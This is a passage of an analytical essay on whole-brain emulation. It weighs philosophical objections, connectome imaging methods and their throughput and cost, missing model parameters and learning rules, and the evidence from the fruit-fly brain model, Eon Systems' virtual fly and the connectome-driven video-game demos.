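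He adds that a low-level description can hide what a system is for. Someone following a long list of instructions such as "decide if these two numbers are equal" might sort a shelf of books correctly without knowing that the task involved books. Conscious Entities' *On the level about computers and minds* (2009) summarises his conclusion about simulating neurons or molecules as "the game is already lost", because we still wouldn't understand the higher levels even if the simulation ran.

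That is a good objection to emulation as a way of explaining the mind, but his example supports emulation as a way of copying one, because the person with the list does sort the books. In his post for The New Atlantis, Schulman listed four questions that emulation must answer: what the mind's program is, what instructions it uses, what the basic unit of the brain is, and which physical properties are irrelevant. Copying a mind requires knowing the basic units, how they behave and what to leave out, but not the program. Schulman told a commenter that he considered it an open question whether a computer could simulate the mind.

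His fourth question, whether the brain has scale separation, is much harder to dismiss, because computers have it by design and the brain wasn't designed. He warned that tiny errors in modelling the basic unit could add up to wildly different behaviour, as they can in a processor that malfunctions at a small but regular rate. The commenter, a physicist, replied that neurons are so noisy that exact biological detail cannot matter. This is a reasonable answer for random errors, which a brain with unreliable synapses must already tolerate, but it doesn't address systematic ones. A model that leaves out a chemical signal makes a similar mistake every time, and averaging over many neurons won't remove it.

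### Mandelbaum's objection

Chemical signals are central to the main philosophical case against emulation. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's requirement that an emulation include all the "relevant properties" of a brain. He argues that nobody can identify them without taking a side in unsettled debates about the mind.

Mandelbaum asks whether a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses between them, would be enough to reproduce a mind. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, which affect every neuron and synapse in the worm *C. elegans* and can switch whole circuits on or off. Drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome. If such states depend on chemistry, he sees two possibilities. Either the functions that make up a mind operate below the level of neurons, so an emulation needs far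 more detail than its supporters hoped, or parts of the mind depend on biological material and no software can have them.

The second possibility comes from the biological theory of consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block supports partly with an experiment on vision. People briefly see three rows of four letters. They can report three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter picks afterwards, but no more than that from the whole display. Block infers that they consciously see all the letters even though they can report only a few, and concludes that consciousness must be more than information being available for report and reasoning. Rival theories define consciousness by what a mental state does and are more compatible with emulation. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains plausible.

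The roadmap does not assume that a wiring diagram is enough, which is the idea that the argument about chemistry refutes. Level 6 includes neurotransmitter concentrations, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that modelling all the modulatory interactions is "probably crucial". They also thought an emulation would very likely need to model chemicals nobody had discovered yet. Mandelbaum says that moving below the neuron undermines non-organicism, because the lower the relevant level, the more we need to know. Finer levels certainly require more data, but on the roadmap's scale they require less understanding of what the brain's parts are for, so the greater danger is that no computer could run the model.

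The biological theory bears on whether an emulation would be conscious, which the definition of superintelligence leaves open. Mandelbaum tries to connect consciousness to superintelligence by arguing that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires and never do any work. I expect this argument to fail for an accurate emulation, because a model that reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour sends the same signals to its muscles when there is a problem to solve, whether or not it feels anything. If the emulation does nothing, the model has left out something that affects behaviour, which is a failure of scale separation that tests can detect. Mandelbaum's objection is much stronger against uploading as a form of immortality, because people who want to survive care whether the copy has experiences.

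Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* raises a related doubt about performance. Brains are robust, adaptable and energy-efficient, and how far this combination depends on living cells is an open question. If it does depend on them, ordinary hardware might need very large resources to run an emulation.

### Why recording living brains joined the list

Zanichelli and colleagues replace the roadmap's three capabilities with recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and building models that run and interact with a body. Mapping covers most of the old scanning and image processing, and modelling combines the rest of translation with simulation. Recording is new to the list, though the roadmap mentioned such data as a way to test models.

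A scan leaves much of a brain's function undetermined. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect but reveal little about the receptors, ion channels and transmitters that determine how strongly they affect one another. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's main uncertainties was how much of a neuron's or synapse's function researchers can deduce from an image. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, sees turning connectomes into working models as the primary challenge today.

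Researchers can use recordings of neural activity to adjust a model's parameters until its neurons fire as the real ones did, then test its predictions against recordings not used in the fitting. But recordings alone often cannot show which neurons drive which. If two neurons tend to fire together, the first may drive the second, the second may drive the first, or a third may drive both. Researchers can distinguish these cases by switching one neuron on or off, for example with light, and seeing how the others respond.

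The 2025 report also sets criteria for a "minimal brain emulation", the least that a model needs to count as an emulation at all. According to the summary on the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, such a model has to:

- cover nearly all the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- include different types of cell;
- represent each neuron as at least a single point that fires;
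- operate on the timescale of those firings.

The report defines "nearly all" neurons as at least 90 per cent, and the website as at least 95 per cent. Point neurons belong at level 4 of the roadmap, the coarse end of the range that the workshop chose. The website's list leaves out neuromodulation and learning, although the report grades models on both. A worm model could therefore omit every chemical that Mandelbaum describes and still qualify. Zanichelli and colleagues state clearly that qualifying is not evidence of accuracy. Their criteria cover what goes into a model, but the roadmap's ladder is based on the model's output, so a minimal emulation might not reach even the third rung.

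Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while resolving individual neurons and spikes, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent this in mammals for the foreseeable future. Human emulation would therefore be impossible for now if it required such a recording of the person being emulated. Their plan is to record and map the brains of the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, learn from them how structure determines function, and apply the result to larger brains. A human emulation would then depend on those findings also holding for human neurons, and researchers would have only sparse recordings from people to check this.

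## Imaging a brain at the resolution of synapses

To trace a connectome, researchers need images sharp enough to follow the thinnest axons and show the 20 to 30 nanometre gap between the two sides of a synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, connectome researchers usually want voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 10 to 20 nanometres wide.

No method comes close to this in a living brain, so every method that can map synapses starts with a dead one. Magnetic resonance imaging can cover a whole human brain, but its voxels are typically a millimetre or more wide, and one cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ voxels 10 nanometres wide. Light microscopes can't separate objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. They also can't pick out single cells more than 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the brain's surface, because the tissue scatters light. X-rays penetrate much further, but the doses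 needed for very fine detail damage the tissue. Electron microscopes have more than enough resolution but can image only exposed surfaces or very thin slices. These limits come from the way light, X-rays and electrons interact with tissue, so better engineering may ease them but seems unlikely to close so large a gap.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

Researchers lose some information at every step:

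1. Fixation. They pump preservative chemicals through the animal's blood vessels as it dies, then take out the brain. This ends all electrical activity. Since they can scan a brain only once, they also get no record of how its synapses were changing.
2. Cutting or swelling. For electron microscopy, a diamond knife cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, or a beam of ions shaves the surface away between images. A lost slice leaves a gap in every neuron that crosses it. For expansion microscopy, technicians infuse thicker slices with a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue with it. If the gel swells unevenly, it distorts the map.
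3. Staining. Heavy metals such as osmium make cell membranes stand out in an electron microscope but leave most of their molecules unidentified. Fluorescent antibodies can identify proteins in expanded tissue, though only the proteins that somebody chose to look for.
4. Imaging. Details much smaller than a voxel disappear. Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, are about 2 nanometres wide, and electron microscopists often can't recover them.
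5. Alignment. Software stacks the images so that each neuron continues from one to the next. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices 20 nanometres thick. The best recent software misaligns only about 0.06 per cent of neighbouring images, but that still means some 30 misalignments along the axon, any of which could break the trace.
6. Tracing. Neural networks decide which voxels belong to the same cell. One common type starts at a point inside a neuron and spreads outwards until it reaches the membrane. These programs sometimes split one neuron into several pieces or merge two neurons into one.
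7. Proofreading. People look for splits and merges and correct them. In the largest maps of mammalian tissue, they have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

Large samples also have seams, because researchers have to cut them into blocks before imaging. In International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michał Januszewski of Google Research explains that his team uses a generative model to make the tissue look seamless. This makes tracing much easier. But the model's output at a seam is only a prediction, and an error could be hard to spot because it would look like ordinary tissue.

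### Electron beams and swollen tissue

Electron microscopy has produced all the large connectomes so far. The fastest machines split their electron beam into 91 beams and record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but sample changes and downtime reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million. An advanced microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about the same. Only a handful of facilities have several of the fastest machines.

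Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can separate details that would otherwise blur together. When the tissue swells sixteenfold, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough to tell them apart. LICONN uses this approach, and in 2025 its developers imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the tracing, after proofreading, was about as accurate as the best work with electron microscopes. LICONN can also distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and show gap junctions. For emulation, a slower mapping method that provides this information may well be more useful than a faster one that doesn't.

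Light-sheet microscopes are much faster because they illuminate a whole plane of tissue and photograph it at once. One, ExA-SPIM, imaged entire mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour. Its resolution is far too coarse for a connectome, although a new lens and greater expansion should bring it to 50–150 nanometres.

| Method | Finest detail | Voxels per second | Microscope | Molecular information |
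|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam electron microscopy | Under 10 nm | 100–200 million on average | Up to $10 million | Very little |
| LICONN | 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | 17 million | Standard confocal | Synapse types, gap junctions |
| ExA-SPIM | 250 nm across, 750 nm in depth | 946 million | $175,000–250,000 | A few colours |

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes tracing easier in a different way, by giving neurons protein barcodes. In its method, PRISM, viruses carry genes for 18 distinguishable proteins into a living brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them, which antibodies later reveal. If a torn slice interrupts an axon, software can find the same barcode on the other side, even across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. In a test on mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than it was with a single colour.

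Eighteen proteins, each either present or absent, give $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, possible barcodes. A mouse has some 70 million neurons, so about 270 would share each barcode, but most of those would be far enough apart for their positions to distinguish them. Getting the genes into enough neurons is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. The neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so mapping a particular person's brain this way would require infecting it with the virus before the person died.

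### The throughput sum

How long a scan takes depends on four quantities: the volume of the brain $V$, the volume of a voxel $v$, the number of voxels a microscope records per second $r$, and the number of times it must go over the tissue for different stains $c$. A single microscope needs

$$T = \frac{cV}{vr}.$$

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, or $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ cubic nanometres. At 10-nanometre resolution, that is $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ voxels. A multi-beam electron microscope recording $2 \times 10^8$ voxels a second would need $6 \times 10^{12}$ seconds, or about 190,000 years, to image the brain once. Finishing in a decade would require 19,000 such microscopes running day and night.

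A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains $5 \times 10^{17}$ voxels of the same size. One microscope would take 79 years to scan it, and twenty could do it in about four. This is a projection, since nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution.

| Set-up | Mouse, microscope-years | Human, microscope-years |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam electron microscope, 10 nm voxels | 79 | 190,000 |
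| LICONN as demonstrated | 380 | 920,000 |
| LICONN's voxels at ExA-SPIM's speed (hypothetical) | 7 | 16,500 |

LICONN takes longer than the electron microscope because its $r$ is more than ten times lower, and its somewhat larger voxels offset only part of that. But its microscopes are cheap, so a laboratory could buy many more of them. Light-sheet optics would raise $r$. Barcodes could allow a larger $v$, because software can still recognise a neuron after losing its outline. An electron microscope would take only 5 years to image a mouse brain with voxels 25 nanometres wide, but barcodes need light microscopes and many stains, which raises $c$. Automated proofreading saves a lot of labour after the scan but doesn't change $T$.

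The last row of the table is the least certain, because ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a much coarser resolution. Expanded samples are also awkward to handle because of their size. Expanding a sample sixteenfold in each direction makes it about 4,100 times larger in volume, so a mouse brain would fill two litres and a human brain almost five cubic metres.

In practice, laboratories image more slowly than even the figures for electron microscopy suggest. The Allen Institute leads a five-year project that plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with two 91-beam microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such machines, or at least 200 microscope-years. Other kinds of electron microscope are slower still. Seven of them ran for a year to image the nervous system of a male fruit fly. A fly's brain is about 0.04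 cubic millimetres, so a multi-beam machine averaging 200 million voxels a second could in theory scan it in under three days. The year-long project also imaged the nerve cord and used a finer resolution, but these probably explain only a small part of the difference.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. At two bytes per voxel, a mouse brain would produce about an exabyte of images, and a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The world had an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. Researchers have compressed such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. Compression at that rate would reduce the human data to about 20 exabytes.

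### What has been mapped

The first connectome, published in 1986, was of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The researchers had hoped to assemble it by computer, but their machine was far too weak, so they traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers. They combined images from eight worms, so the connectome is not a map of any single worm's nervous system.

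The first complete map of an adult fly's brain followed in 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Unveil the First-Ever Complete Map of an Adult Fruit Fly’s Brain* reports that researchers cut the brain of a female fly into 7,050 slices and took 21 million pictures of them. Automated tracing made the project practical. Tracing by hand had taken 11.2 hours per neuron, and at that rate the whole brain would have taken nearly 800 person-years. Proofreading the automated version took 33 person-years. Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain* puts the total length of the brain's wiring at 149.2 metres.

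In September 2026, *Cell* published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Janelia Research Campus had announced the map eleven months earlier in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). Because it includes the nerve cord, which does much the same job as a spinal cord, researchers can now follow whole circuits from the eyes to the legs. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives 124 million synaptic connections, but International Business Times gives more than 300 million. The two may be counting different things, since a single sending site in a fly's brain usually faces several receiving cells. Either way, the male's total can't safely be compared with the female's.

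Researchers have so far mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The MICrONS project, which ended in 2025, mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, where it had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the animal was alive. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, the team cut the block into 25,000 slices and produced 1.6 petabytes of data. The magazine's figure of 200,000 neurons probably includes other cells, since Zanichelli and colleagues give 100,000 to 120,000. The largest human sample, less than a millionth of a brain, is a piece of cortex that surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy.

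| Sample | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | About 300 | Several thousand | Traced by hand |
| Female fly, brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Complete |
| Human cortex, 1.05 mm³, 2024 | About 16,000 | 150 million | 104 cells at first release |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³, 2025 | 100,000–120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 neurons |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 124 million | Complete |

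The mouse sample contains several times as many synapses as either fly, but it would be much less useful for an emulation. Many of its axons leave the block, so nobody can tell where they lead or where many of the incoming signals come from. Mapping more separate blocks would not solve this, because researchers have to follow axons from one block to the next. The flies are the largest animals in the table whose entire brains researchers have mapped.

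### The price of a mouse connectome

According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. For 70 million neurons, the proofreading comes to between $100 and $300 each, which is plausible by the standards of the time. Correcting the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron's axon in the MICrONS data takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. The average neuron should cost less, because pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace and nearly three quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are much smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues put the total cost of proofreading at "upwards of $1 billion", which is compatible with Wellcome's range but suggests a much lower figure.

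In the Asimov Press essay, a contributor to the 2025 report now estimates that the whole map would cost about $100 million and take five years. The estimate relies on expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER, a proofreading system from Google Research. PATHFINDER joins traced fragments into many possible neurons, and a separate model then uses a larger region to identify those with plausible shapes. In a preprint, its developers report that it makes proofreading 84 times faster.

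An 84-fold reduction would bring Wellcome's proofreading estimate down to $83–250 million. The essay's figure for PATHFINDER, 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, gives a similar result. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain's $5 \times 10^{11}$ cubic micrometres would take about 7.4 million hours. If these are hours of human work, that is 3,700 person-years, or $74 million at $10 an hour. That would leave $26 million for everything else, including imaging that Wellcome expected to cost at least $200 million.

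The $100 million claim therefore depends on barcodes removing much of the remaining proofreading, and on cheap light microscopes replacing electron microscopes. PATHFINDER achieved its 84-fold gain on high-quality electron-microscope images, whereas barcodes and cheap imaging both need expanded tissue. The gain may carry over to expanded tissue, because LICONN's developers reused tracing software from electron microscopy. But they tested LICONN on about a five-hundred-thousandth of a mouse brain, and E11 Bio tested PRISM on a fifty-thousandth. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and the order of $1 billion. The essay's figure is at the bottom of that range and looks more like a target than an estimate.

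Current projects cover much less than a whole mouse brain. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health began a five-year, $150 million programme to develop the tools. It includes the Allen Institute's project and another, led by Harvard, to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, about 2 per cent of the brain. Changes in federal funding seem to have affected the Harvard project in 2025, though the technical work apparently continues. In September 2026, NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) reported on a new imaging observatory led by Davi Bock, whose team imaged the female fly's brain. Its planned samples include mouse neurons, sharks' eyes and microscopic parasites. The $19 million grant covers five years and is less than a tenth of what Wellcome expected to spend on imaging one mouse brain.

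## From brain images to a working model

One can write a connectome as a grid of numbers with a row and a column for every neuron, in which each entry counts the synapses from one neuron to another. To run it as a model, somebody also has to specify what each neuron does when signals arrive through those synapses. The grid leaves out most of what this requires:

| What is missing | Why it matters |
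|---|---|
| Sign | A synapse can excite the next neuron or inhibit it |
| Strength and delay | The number of synapses is only a rough guide to how much current passes between two neurons, and says nothing about how soon |
| Ion channels | They determine how easily a neuron fires and whether it fires without input |
| Neuromodulators | They change how whole circuits respond, for example when an animal is hungry |
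| Gap junctions | They pass current directly between neurons |
| Glia | These cells surround neurons and affect their signals, but nobody knows how much of this an emulation needs |

Researchers can infer some of this from the images. In fly brains, software predicts each neuron's main transmitter from its appearance under an electron microscope, and the transmitter usually indicates the sign. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that modellers borrow the remaining values from earlier experiments, guess them, or adjust them until the model behaves properly.

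### One wiring diagram, three behaviours

Phantom, Scapula and Roundup are types of neuron in the circuit that makes a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. Phantom connects to Scapula, and Scapula connects to Roundup, which helps to drive the motor neuron. Suppose that Phantom fires at a rate $P$ and inhibits Scapula. In a very simple model, Scapula and Roundup then fire at the rates

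$$S = \max(0,\ b_S - P), \qquad R = \max(0,\ b_R + kS).$$

Here $b_S$ and $b_R$ are the rates at which Scapula and Roundup would fire if left alone, and $k$ is $-1$ if Scapula inhibits Roundup and $+1$ if it excites Roundup.

| Parameters | Roundup's rate, Phantom silent | Roundup's rate, Phantom firing at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $b_S = 0,\ b_R = 0,\ k = -1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $b_S = 10,\ b_R = 5,\ k = -1$ | 0 | 5 |
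| $b_S = 10,\ b_R = 5,\ k = +1$ | 15 | 5 |

With the same wiring, activating Phantom can do nothing, start Roundup firing, or cut its firing by two thirds.

This problem seems to have caused a wrong prediction in a real model. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated a fly's brain in which every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, as in the top row of the table. Their model predicts that activating Phantom won't extend the proboscis, but in real flies it does. They suspect that Scapula normally inhibits Roundup and that Phantom removes that inhibition, as in the middle row.

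### Measuring what the images leave out

Very different parameters may fit the same recording of neural activity. Suppose an experimenter can record the neurons Phantom and Roundup but not a third neuron, Scapula. While Phantom is silent, Roundup is silent too, whether Scapula is inhibiting it or all three neurons are inactive. The experimenter can distinguish these two cases by activating Phantom.

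Researchers do this by giving chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel and shining light on them. Zanichelli and colleagues want to use the technique to measure an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. Stimulating a worm's 302 neurons one at a time would take 302 experiments, if researchers could record all the other neurons each time. A fly would take about 140,000 experiments, and more if the results differ between hungry and well-fed flies.

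Molecular labels could reduce the number of experiments. Antibodies can show which receptors a synapse has, even in dead tissue, and the receptors affect how strongly it responds. But researchers first have to learn how labels relate to behaviour by measuring both in the same animals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe data on structure and activity from the same individual as exceptionally rare, and the few maps of this kind often lack the labels.

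Where measurements are missing, modellers can train a model on something the animal does, such as detecting motion, and keep the parameters that work. Shiu and colleagues mention a fly model trained this way with 734 free parameters. The more parameters a modeller can adjust, the easier it is to find a solution that works but differs from the fly's.

All these methods would work better with fuller recordings. As of September 2025, the fullest recordings covered about 80 per cent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish's brain and half of those in a worm. They used calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when active, and typically took 1 to 30 images a second. A neuron firing 100 times a second fires at least three times per image, so its spikes blur together.

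Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond but reach at most a few thousand neurons. Voltage imaging, a newer optical method, has followed tens of thousands of zebrafish neurons at close to the speed of spikes, but only for short periods. Calcium imaging has recorded about a million neurons in mice, a little over 1 per cent of the brain. Human recordings come from patients and cover tiny volumes. Most recordings of any animal last minutes or hours, often with its head clamped in place. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemicals that modulate neurons.

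### Signalling and learning

Neurons exchange signals in milliseconds. A synapse can become stronger or weaker for a few seconds after heavy use, or for hours or longer after learning. Over days, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. An emulation needs update rules for all these changes, but most brain models keep their synapses fixed.

A model with fixed synapses can't learn anything lasting, because no change in it outlasts its activity. In the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, a neuron's voltage decays towards its resting value with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A tenth of a second after the last spike, less than 1 per cent of any disturbance remains, and the model responds to sugar just as it did the first time. Some networks can hold information in continuing activity, much as people keep a telephone number in mind by repeating it, but they lose it when the activity stops.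 An emulated researcher with fixed synapses could not remember the morning's results in the afternoon.

When a fly learns to avoid an odour that comes with a shock, dopamine weakens synapses from the neurons that respond to the odour. A simple update rule for this is

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\, x_j D,$$

where $w_j$ is the strength of the synapse from odour neuron $j$, $x_j$ is that neuron's firing rate, $D$ is the amount of dopamine and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. A connectome shows which dopamine neurons reach which synapses. It doesn't show the value of $\eta$, how late the dopamine can arrive and still have an effect, or how long the change lasts.

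More scanning won't reveal these numbers, because a scan records each synapse at only one moment. Suppose a synapse is 20 per cent larger in a trained fly than the matching one in an untrained fly. The training may have enlarged it, or the two flies may have differed from the start. Comparing many flies would show the average effect of training, but not how a synapse responds to its own history of signals. Experimenters can measure the same synapse repeatedly in living tissue in a dish, but the rules they find there may not hold in an animal behaving normally.

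Update rules also seem more sensitive to chemistry than fast signalling. Benzodiazepines, for example, can stop people from forming new memories while they can still hold a conversation. A model with accurate signalling and slightly wrong update rules might therefore behave like the original for a minute but drift away from it over weeks, which tests lasting a few seconds can't detect.

### The worm

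*C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. Researchers mapped its nervous system in 1986 and now have about ten complete connectomes, from both sexes and several stages of development. Contributors to OpenWorm, an open-source project, have been trying to build a digital worm since 2011. BAAIWorm, a more recent model, connects detailed neurons to a simulated body in a simulated environment and reproduces basic movement. But its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, and it does not represent any particular worm. Forty years after the first map, researchers still don't have a model they agree is an emulation.

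Part of the reason is that the worm's wiring predicts its activity rather badly. Shiu and colleagues cite experimental evidence that anatomical connections alone do not explain how activity spreads between the worm's neurons. Some signals travel outside the synapses, as chemicals that diffuse between cells.

Sceptics can fairly cite the worm as evidence that a connectome is not enough. It is weaker evidence against emulation in general, because nobody has yet had a full set of recordings and perturbations to go with the worm's connectome. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating any brain.

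### The fly brain model and its tests

The model of Shiu and colleagues includes 127,400 neurons from the female fly's connectome and treats them all alike. The voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau},$$

where $g_i$ is the input it has recently received, $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5. When another neuron fires, $g_i$ jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them, upwards if that neuron excites and downwards if it inhibits. A neuron fires when its voltage has risen 7 millivolts above rest. By these equations, a single incoming spike achieves this only if it arrives through about 160 synapses, so neurons usually need many spikes close together. The figure of 0.275 is the only parameter that the modellers were free to choose.

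The researchers tested the model on two circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

They also compared the model with living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was right about 101 types, or 95 per cent, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been right about 92, or 87 per cent. Stronger evidence is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that worked, with only one false alarm.

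Two other results are harder to explain as luck. Researchers had thought that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that activating them would inhibit feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In the cleaning circuit, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. From the synapse counts, one would expect both groups to activate it, but the model predicted that only the group with 103 would do so strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this.

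The model got 91 per cent of its 164 predictions right, or 84 per cent excluding the 106 neuron types in the light experiment. This is the best evidence so far that researchers can infer a good deal of function from structure, at least for short reactions that run from a sense organ to a muscle. One error involved Usnea, a neuron type that matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Further experiments suggested that Usnea works partly by releasing neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model leaves out. The modellers also did not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

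Success with the fly may not carry over to mammals. Mineault notes that wiring varies little between flies and determines much of what the brain does, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A model with fixed synapses therefore approximates a fly's brain better than a person's.

### A fly brain in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. According to Futurism, its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the behaviours came from "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, although nobody has yet mapped one. The launch text, which appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives the brain model's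 accuracy as 95 per cent. That figure matches the light experiment, but the accuracy for all the predictions was 91 per cent.

Eon's technical account is much more modest. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company describes the fly as an integration of published parts:

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | The model of Shiu and colleagues; Shiu now works for Eon |
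| Vision | A published model of 64 types of visual neuron, which so far has little influence on behaviour |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, in a physics simulator |
| Links from brain to body | A handful of neurons, with effects that Eon's programmers set by hand |
| Leg movements | Published controllers, slightly modified, that had learned to imitate walking flies |

The brain model and the virtual body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. If the virtual fly touches sugar, the program activates the brain model's taste neurons. If the proboscis motor neuron then fires, the body feeds. Two types of neuron control steering and another controls forward speed. A real fly sends commands to its body through more than 1,000 neurons. The brain model influences when the fly turns, cleans itself or eats, but separate software produces the leg movements that make the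 video lifelike.

Neuroscientists quickly objected. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that any random network might make the body walk if connected this way. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point with a model they call a digital sphinx. They connected a worm's connectome to the virtual fly's body through an artificial neural network, which they trained by trial and error until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its connectome can hardly contain instructions for walking.

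The comparison with Eon's fly is not exact. The Transmitter reports that Eon also joined its parts by trial-and-error training, but Eon says that programmers chose the links by hand and that the controllers had learned by imitation. *The digital sphinx* also has gaps, according to its public reviews. Brunton's team suggested that a random network would do as well as the worm's connectome but had not tried one. One reviewer added that the connectome may have contributed something, because worm circuits produce rhythms and walking is rhythmic. Even so, *The digital sphinx* shows that realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic brain.

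Shiu largely conceded the point. He told The Transmitter that the simulated fly is "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Eon Systems also warns against taking it as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. The video shows that a brain model can trigger plausible behaviour in a body, but it adds little evidence that the brain model is accurate, because Shiu's team had already tested the feeding and cleaning circuits without a body.

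### Flies that play video games

Berg, Beckett and colleagues published their paper on the male fly's map, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, on 3 September 2026. Within days, programmers had connected models based on the map to video games. These models could include the nerve cord, which Eon's brain model lacked. But flies have no neuron for firing a gun, so the programmers had to invent that part.

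Alex Wormuth's version of the shooting game Doom is the most ambitious of these projects. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates 3,335 neurons that detect light and 811 that detect colour. The program then converts the network's activity into turning, moving and shooting. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026) notes that the developers designed this conversion and that it does not reproduce how a fly controls its movements.

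Wormuth also gave the model a way to learn. When the player's character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of about 4,200 connections. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports his warning that there is no proof of learning and that an earlier version failed tests of conditioning. The character still doesn't survive after thousands of rounds. We can infer little about the connectome from this failure, since the fault could equally lie in the update rule, the conversion into game controls, or the choice of a task that no fly brain could do.

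The other demonstrations show even less. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a video in which Jessica Paquette's model controls Mario and repeatedly makes him jump into walls. In another project, a fly appears to play Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music. Mineault reports that the project's maker trained the fly too heavily on one song, and that it fails on others and hardly uses what it sees. Some programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or changed the strengths of its connections. In those cases, he says, the connectome is "beside the point". He considers it an unsolved research problem to run a full loop from the senses to movement through an intact connectome.

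### Telling an emulation from an imitation

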